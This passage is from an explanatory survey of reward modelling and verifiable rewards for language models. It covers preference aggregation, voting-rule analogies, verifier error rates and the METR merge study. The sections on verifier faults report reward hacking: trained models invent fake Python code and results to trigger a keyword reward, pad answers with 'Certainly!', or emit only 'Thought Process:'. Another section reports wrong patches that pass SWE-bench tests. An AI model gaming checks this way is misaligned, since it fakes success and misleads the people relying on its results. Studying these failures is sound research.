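The researchers also tested whether developers can recover the grades later. They froze reward models trained with the older methods, then fitted the boundaries. The best of these models predicted the exact grade in 16.1% of test comparisons, while a model that learned scores and boundaries together reached 29.7%. Saving the grades to fit boundaries later is therefore a poor substitute for training the reward model on them.

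*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of preference strength in data that annotators produce anyway. It ranks comparisons from strong to weak preference and trains the reward model to score the preferred response further ahead when the preference is stronger. The most useful signal was how much four annotators agreed, which is again a measure of consistency. Ranking by it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and ranking by response time didn't help.

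Whitfill and Slocum asked about strength of preference more directly, using a method from economics. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one high-value pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?".

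In a test of the method, annotators compared pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on choices did so in 83.3%. When used to train a full language model, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% for payments and 51.1% for choices). Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, but training on choices did better on differences of style. The gain came from getting more of the important cases right, as the method intends. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the theory assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

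A developer who pays for information about the strength of preferences also needs a training method that keeps it. GRPO would lose much of this information, because rewards of 100, 0, 0, 0 on a medical prompt and 0.2, 0, 0, 0 on a spelling prompt produce the same advantages. Whitfill and Slocum avoided this problem by using a version of DPO that fits the amounts themselves.

### When choices are enough

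Little of this matters when one criterion dominates the judgement and the scores only rank answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge compares solutions to the seating problem and cares only whether the answer is 24. Every preference then has the same reason and the same strength. Two correct answers tie, but the judge has no preference between them for the model to learn. If the developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the size of its lead doesn't matter, and any bonus for the prompt raises all ten scores equally.

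The condolence message doesn't meet these conditions, because the judge weighs honesty against warmth and length, and an invented memory is a much worse fault than a clumsy phrase. Wang and colleagues' results fit this difference. The reward model trained on choices alone had the highest score in the table for reasoning, which pairs correct answers to maths and coding prompts with incorrect ones. It had the lowest score for Chat-Hard, where both answers are good and one is better.

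## What happens to the score when judges disagree?

Developers usually train a reward model on choices pooled from many annotators, without identifying who made each choice. If 60% of annotators prefer a warm condolence message and 40% prefer a plain one, each message still gets a single score. Training therefore settles the disagreement by some rule, even if the developer never chose one. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, much like voting systems.

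### The vote inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another output, averaged over all the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

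Suppose judges compare three condolence drafts. A is long and warm, B is short and plain, and C is one formal sentence. 60% of the judges rank A over B over C. The other 40% find A overbearing and rank B over C over A. A then beats each rival by 60% to 40%, while B beats C every time. The average win rates are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) ÷ 2 = 0.2

B gets the top score, although a majority prefers A to B.

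This happens because the loss is lowest when each output's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. With C fixed at 0, the best scores here are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. They imply these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the errors cancel in each draft's total. A should win 120 points over its two comparisons, and 42 + 78 is 120.

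B ranks first only because the comparisons include C, a weak draft. If the judges compared only A and B, A would lead by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and training would favour A instead. Judges can exploit this. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours instead of drafts, and calls the result counterintuitive. But no judge ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, so a developer who wants a message that few people dislike might deliberately choose Borda count.

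### Preferences that go round in a circle

In that example the majority at least has a consistent order. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three outputs, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. Three groups of equal size can produce this pattern even though each has a perfectly consistent ranking:

- X over Y over Z
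- Y over Z over X
- Z over X over Y

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the 18th-century French philosopher who described such voting paradoxes.

No scores can reproduce it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a lead of ln((2/3) ÷ (1/3)), which is ln 2. The three leads would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

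(r(X) − r(Y)) + (r(Y) − r(Z)) + (r(Z) − r(X)) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts that every comparison is a coin toss.

How much a cycle worsens the fit depends on which outputs the reward model can distinguish. A reward model first turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score from that list. Dong and colleagues measure the excess loss, which is how much worse the scores fit than the exact win rates would, and split it into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the embedding omits differences between outputs. The agreement cost comes from win rates that the embedding preserves but no set of scores can match.

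In their example, X has one feature, Y has another, and Z has both. Say that X mentions the father and Y offers help. An embedding that records only whether a draft mentions the father can't distinguish X from Z. Y loses to X two-thirds of the time and beats Z two-thirds of the time, so it comes out level with the merged pair. This hides the cycle, and equal scores fit the remaining preferences exactly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 for each comparison of two different drafts. An embedding that records both features has no embedding loss, but it reveals the cycle. Equal scores are still the best available, so the agreement cost is now about 0.057 and the total error is unchanged.

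More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that as an embedding gains detail, a lower limit on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower limit on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. They tested this on ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of kinds of sushi (Sushi) and people's choices between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and they conclude that the largest embedding can be worse than a smaller one.

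Cycles alone can't explain that last result. If a detailed embedding keeps everything in a coarser one, the reward model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. So with a perfect fit, the agreement cost never rises by more than the embedding loss falls. If their total rises, there must be another cause, such as a fitting procedure that stops before it finds the best scores. In the tests of DPO, the researchers didn't refit the policy at each size; they only averaged its implied scores within groups of outputs. But a larger reward model still can't remove the part of the error that comes from cycles.

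Not every cycle matters for training. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no output beats all the others head to head, the preferences must contain a cycle. The converse is false, because three poor drafts can form a cycle while a fourth draft beats them all. In that case, the policy only has to produce the fourth.

### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

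If every judge ranks one draft above another, Borda count does too, because the first draft has the higher average win rate. Real reward models can lose this guarantee because they can't compute every possible function. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an output by a fixed weight and add the results. When trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, such a model can score one output above another that every judge prefers, which violates the principle economists call Pareto optimality.

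A version of their example uses three drafts with two features:

| Draft | Warmth | Practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Effusive | 3 | 2 |
| Friendly | 2 | 2 |
| Bare | 1 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the judges value both features equally, so they rank the effusive draft first and the bare one last. The remaining third want as little warmth as possible and don't care about help, so they rank the drafts in the opposite order. The scores that best fit these votes are evenly spaced, and a model can match them using warmth alone. The reward model therefore scores each draft at about 0.47 times its warmth and gives no weight to help.

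Suppose a new draft has a warmth of 0.9 and 1.3 units of help. Both groups prefer it to the bare draft because its features add up to 2.2 instead of 2 and it is slightly less warm. Yet the reward model scores it at 0.42 and the bare draft at 0.47. The new draft was not in the training data, but Ge and colleagues show that the reversal can occur even when the data include the unanimous comparison. They add outputs so close to the original ones that the fit hardly changes.

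The failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. The proofs rely on outputs with specially chosen features, so they don't show how often the failure occurs. Because large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, Hollender and Kraiczy instead apply the principle to a few written criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each as a voter. An answer that is better on every criterion should then never score lower than one that is worse on all of them.

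Ge and colleagues examined a second principle, pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should follow that ranking. In the example with A, B and C, that ranking is A over B over C, and the Bradley-Terry scores do not follow it, even with no limit on the reward model's flexibility.

One remedy is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear reward models respect unanimity when the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two options in each comparison differ by the same amount. Developers could approximate this by giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison. Majority consistency can still fail, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. When two camps are nearly equal in size, majority consistency requires the scores to follow the larger one completely, and to switch sides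 if a few judges change their minds.

Another option is to change what the loss counts. According to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Xiao and colleagues satisfied both principles with a loss that counts only the majority's side of each comparison, for reward models free to give any scores. A developer needs several judgements of each pair to find out what the majority prefers. This approach fails for linear reward models. Ge and colleagues prove that, with these models, any rule based only on majority preferences will sometimes override a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues' own rule ranks outputs by head-to-head wins while protecting unanimous preferences, and it satisfies both principles as long as a linear reward could represent each judge's ranking.

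Nasipuri and colleagues dropped that condition by letting each output's score depart from the linear formula where necessary. These corrections don't carry over to new outputs, so the researchers also trained the linear part to need few of them. On one dataset of real preferences, the linear part alone broke the two principles 16.12% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model did.

Dong and colleagues also report Xiao and colleagues' more reassuring result that reward models follow the majority when a single evaluator judges each comparison. When the recorded choices contain no cycle, some ranking agrees with all of them, and the loss can approach zero only if the scores follow that ranking. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. If a different randomly chosen judge compares each pair of drafts A, B and C, the three verdicts all match the real majorities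 only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and they form a cycle 24% of the time. Real datasets usually have one judgement per pair, but a reward model generalises across similar pairs from different judges, so it pools their votes again.

### When disagreement is noise

Whether this matters depends on why the judges disagree. If they disagree about whether the answer to the seating problem is 24, some of them have miscounted. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases the usual method's scores rank outputs by their underlying values, provided that all judges share those values and their errors are random and of the same kind for every output. More judges make the ranking more reliable.

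More judges wouldn't settle whether a condolence message should be warm or plain, because neither side is mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information lower. This slightly improves the service for most users but could leave a poorer student without the money to attend college. The pooled choices don't record who made each one or how much was at stake. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of each output from such choices, however many there are. They also warn that giving extra weight to strong preferences could give control to the people with the most extreme views.

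If each judge chooses only once, we can't distinguish two fixed camps split 60/40 from identical judges who each pick the warm draft 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would help, because people who choose at random often change their answer, while people with settled tastes mostly repeat it. A clear cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, would also help. Random errors of the same kind for every output can't produce one, because they leave the majority favoring the more valuable output in each pair.

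Evidence from everyday chatbot use suggests that much of the disagreement on subjective tasks is real. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, analysed 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. They kept creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Users named a winner in 78.8% of cases, but when two other people reviewed 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable in over 92%. (The researchers had already removed pairs that users called equally bad, which raises this figure.)

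They then had the language model GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer. The reasons that favoured the winning answers were no different overall from those that favoured the losing ones. For example, some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

Seven publicly available reward models predicted the users' choices with an average accuracy of 60.0% to 68.7%. The best of them scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which gives more weight to correctness, and another scored only 59.0%. The gap between those two models was 25.1 points on RewardBench 2 but 6.4 points on the subjective comparisons.

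Disagreement between users limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If 65% of people prefer one answer and 35% the other, a reward model with no information about who is asking can't be right more than 65% of the time. Accuracy scores in the sixties might therefore be close to the best possible, but Jia and colleagues didn't measure how often a second user would have picked the same winner. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the reward model and how much from disagreement.

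### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of possible scores. In one version of their distributional preference learning, each output gets a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide spread marks an output that judges are likely to disagree about.

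They tested both versions on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models' training data didn't label which was which. In the first version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% with the harmlessness data alone. With both halves combined, the figure fell to 53%, so the conflict was detectable even without labels.

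The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows show the version with fixed scores:

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
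| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of an output's distribution, so it is low whenever even a small part of the distribution is very low. It more than halved the error rate compared with the mean, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points compared with the standard model. The mean score did worse than the standard model on harmful answers, so the benefit came from the caution. The researchers measured what the reward models preferred, and didn't train a chatbot on them. The first percentile is also a single number, and it depends on the most critical judgements. That suits dangerous requests better than condolence messages, where it would penalise any draft that a few people strongly dislike.

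A spread shows that people disagree, but not which output suits which person. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits the reward into many scores, one for each of the main ways in which chosen and rejected answers differ. A few comparisons from a new user then determine the weight of each score. Length can have its own score even if half of the judges want longer answers and half want shorter ones, preferences that would cancel out in a single pooled score. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first of these scores tends to follow the majority's preference, while the others capture different qualities.

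Users can also state what they want. Jia and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a list of criteria along with the prompt and the answers. It picked the answer that fitted the criteria 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o had written those criteria after reading both answers, as reasons for preferring one of them. The result therefore shows that a reward model can apply a stated preference, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict the choices of a user who describes their taste in advance.

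Even with a separate score for each person, a developer still has to decide how to train one policy for everybody. The prompt could include the user's preferences, so that "keep it plain" leads to draft B. If those preferences aren't available, somebody still has to combine the scores. One method described in the same survey, MaxMin training, raises the score of whichever group is worst served. It protects minorities in a way that Borda count doesn't, but it requires comparing scores between groups. Choices between pairs of answers don't fix the zero point of a group's scores, so which group counts as worst served may depend on how the developer aligned the scales.

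*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes two other methods that don't use scores, Nash learning from human feedback and maximal lotteries. In Nash learning, a preference model compares two outputs directly and predicts how often people would choose the first. Because it doesn't derive this prediction from a separate score for each output, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that this is the same solution as a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random among the options.

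In the example with A, B and C, such a policy would always write A, because a majority prefers it to each of the other drafts. The majority would always get its first choice, and the other 40% would always get the draft they like least. In the example with the cycle, the policy would write X, Y and Z a third of the time each. Each group would then get its favourite draft a third of the time, but only by chance, even if asking the user one question would have shown which draft to write.

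## Why does a pass-or-fail reward work so well in mathematics and code?

Judges who disagree about the seating problem can list the arrangements and will all arrive at 24, so they need no voting rule. The verdict is nearly binary, since 23 is hardly more useful than 50 to someone who needs the number. A program can compare an answer with 24 in a fraction of a second and will return the same verdict every time.

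A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible scores, so the developer doesn't have to estimate from people's choices how far apart the scores of different answers should be. A reward of 1 also means the same thing on every prompt, so the average reward is the share of answers that pass. Because checking takes little effort, the developer can score answers as fast as training produces them, including answers unlike any that people have graded.

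A pass-or-fail reward does need a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the speed of learning depends on the success rate, in a simplified model where every answer is either right or wrong. If c is the share of right answers and the verifier makes no mistakes, GRPO raises c at a speed proportional to

(c × (1 − c))^1.5

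With a pass-or-fail reward, a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time. It learns about a fifth as fast when 10% of its answers are right, less than a hundredth as fast when 1% are, and not at all when none are.

### Matching answers, running tests and checking proofs

To check a maths answer, the verifier first finds it, usually in a box that the prompt told the model to use. It then tidies the notation and tests whether the answer equals the reference, as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression. A policy that answers "4!" to the seating problem is right, because 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but a verifier that only compares text will reject it if the reference is "24".

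These rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the maths answers that such checkers accept are right, but that they reject 7–14% of right answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, and four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Adding a full stop or line break at the end was often enough for a rejection. One of the four also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. When the reference answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

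Code verifiers tend to err by accepting faulty programs, because no set of tests covers every input. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests missed 9–18% of faulty programs.

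Tests for changes to large programs leave more room for wrong patches to pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. The attacker was searching for such patches, so an ordinary model's wrong patches would pass less often. Adding tests doesn't always fix the problem. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

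Proofs allow a much stricter check. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Its checker, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and earlier results. A lucky guess or a persuasive argument with a gap therefore gets no reward.

Checking proofs by program works best when the theorem's statement is short. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. A person can confirm that a Lean version of that statement matches the intended theorem, and Lean can check the proof, however long it is.

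Other statements are harder to get right. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement expresses the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 possible defects in five Lean benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. One system automatically translated ordinary maths answers into Lean before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

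### How errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of a, and a right answer earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. It is negative for a verifier that passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and training on such a verifier makes the policy worse.

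Gupta and Joshi quote the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 |
| Judge model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 |

The rule checker keeps about 90% of the difference between right and wrong answers, and the judge model keeps about half. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed to reach the same accuracy.

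GRPO complicates this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ s, where s is that standard deviation, and s depends on how often the policy is right. For the two MATH-500 verifiers, the formula gives these gaps:

| Share of answers that are right | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Judge model |
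|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |

False positives do the most harm on problems that the policy usually fails. On these harder problems, the judge model provides less than a third of the signal that a perfect checker would. If 10 of 100 answers are right, the judge passes about 8 of them but also about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewards are wrong. The rule checker passes about 9 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

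Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with tests and then changed some rewards at random, at fixed rates. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training, and afterwards it solved:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
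| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives because they make the standard deviation of the reward, s, larger. With 12.8% of answers right, J ÷ s is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives.

A developer who knows both of a verifier's error rates can remove the bias on average by replacing each reward r with (r − a) ÷ J, where a is the share of wrong answers the verifier passes and J is the share of right answers it passes minus a. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. This correction has no effect in GRPO, because shifting or scaling all of a group's rewards doesn't change the training signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore estimates the error rates and corrects the signal after GRPO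 normalizes the rewards. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the remaining noise, so the correction helps least with the worst verifiers.

### Errors that fall at random

A grading error is random if its probability is the same for every right answer and the same for every wrong one, though the two probabilities may differ. The policy then can't learn to exploit or avoid these errors. A wrong answer may be rewarded once, but the next answer with the same fault will probably fail, and over many samples right answers still earn more reward. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that as long as J is positive, errors delay learning but don't change the final accuracy.

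Their experiments stopped after two passes through the data, too soon to test that prediction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it with two smaller Qwen models on school maths problems, adding random errors and then generating more answers to each question to compensate. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation, so in practice a delay can be long enough to amount to a loss of accuracy.

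Even so, some models tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. They reversed whole questions because they expected random errors in the rewards for individual answers only to slow training. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without reversals. With 50% reversed (J = 0), the model failed to learn.

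Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. With 30% of questions reversed, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0, even though J was 0.4, for which the formula predicts slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, and say that their finding holds mainly for models that can already reason well.

Another experiment in the same paper supports that explanation. Qwen received a reward for using any of 40 phrases such as "First, I need to", whether or not its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. If rewarding phrases alone can raise accuracy that much, the model must already have been able to do most of the mathematics, and training mainly brought out useful habits.

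The result is therefore partly specific to Qwen. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The test may have been in that model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods based on noisy or random rewards don't carry over to Llama or to OLMo, another family of models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split with corrupted answer keys. Qwen models still did well on new problems, while Llama models did worse on them despite earning high rewards in training.

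Wrong answer keys also do more harm than random reversals, because a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the keys. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than after training that rewarded any boxed answer. An earlier study had found a loss of less than 5% from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang examined its data and excluded 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys. Most of the excluded keys were right answers that differed from an incomplete reference or were written in another form.

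Human errors caused a similar loss. In a sample of 600 problems that ask for a database query, 62% needed correction. Training on the uncorrected sample lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A verifier's error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a notation, so the policy can change how often the error occurs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect verifier exists. They built one kind of error at a time into the verifier, trained two models for 500 steps, and measured pass@1, the share of new problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Before training, pass@1 was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

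| Verifier's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
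| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding a single word, "python", made the difference between 85.6% and 0.6%. The model learned to earn the reward by writing what looked like Python code, which was never run, and then inventing a result. In one example, it gave −33.05 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. The model could have added the word to a correct solution, but in its earlier training the word had come with code, and the reward reinforced the habit of writing both.

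When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly solved the sum correctly. But once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned 1, so the advantages in each group were 0 and the model stopped improving. The same thing happened when the verifier accepted answers within 10%. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, which brought J to about 0. J changed because it describes a verifier on one set of answers, and training changed the answers.

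Egashira and colleagues compared many three-word triggers to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. They looked at how common each trigger was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers found in better answers usually led to a plateau, and common triggers found in worse answers led to a collapse. Rare triggers found in worse answers tended to disappear during training. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt endlessly, with a final accuracy of about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers, which were about as poor as those containing "reason step by", but the model dropped the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

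The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained model will do. When the researchers limited the accepted wrong answers to a range on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier fault triggered by that word had no effect on it.

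Systematic false negatives usually do less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them while still solving the problem. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums, though later than they otherwise would have. If the verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, a model can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing from those problems.

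Egashira and colleagues planted these faults and used simple sums as tasks, but verifiers in actual use can produce the same collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that accepted some responses containing only a generic opening phrase. After training against this judge, the policy produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs.

Other natural faults do little harm. In a study of MBPP, another set of Python problems, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. Wrong programs that pass weak tests may share no feature that the policy could learn to reproduce.

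### Degrees of verifiability

Verifiability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the checker as well as the subject. The two MATH-500 verifiers judged answers to the same problems, yet one had a J of 0.896 and the other 0.502. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers also vary by subject, recognising 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* shows that checkers differ widely in how many mistakes they catch. Tests caught 82–91% of faulty programs, and constraint checks caught 35–56% of wrong solutions to logic puzzles. A language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore at least 87% and its J at most 0.13, even though the problems were mathematical.

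Judge models can recognise right answers in forms that a rule misses, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers, and the policy may learn to produce the ones they accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings, with no answer attached, 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. One reward model for mathematics was instead too strict, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones, which gives it a J of 0.588.

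One method combines the two kinds of checker. It runs a small language model only when the rule checker rejects an answer, to catch correct answers written in unusual forms. This raised accuracy by 2.6–2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but the method's developers didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

All these error rates also depend on what counts as a right answer. The nonsensical solution to the seating problem gives the right number, so a checker that accepts it is correct if only the number matters. If the reasoning must also be valid, accepting it is a false positive, and the same checker has a lower J on the same answers. *Cliff* (2026) compared an answer checker with a language model that also read the reasoning. The two agreed on 85–90% of responses, and the disagreements included correct final answers whose reasoning the language model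 rejected.

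## What do passed tests and checked proofs leave out?

A verifier can be right about everything it checks and still accept work that a competent judge would send back. For code, the natural judges are maintainers, the programmers who look after a project and decide which proposed changes to merge. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed the tests.

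### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed. The model's change must then pass hidden tests.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a main reason.

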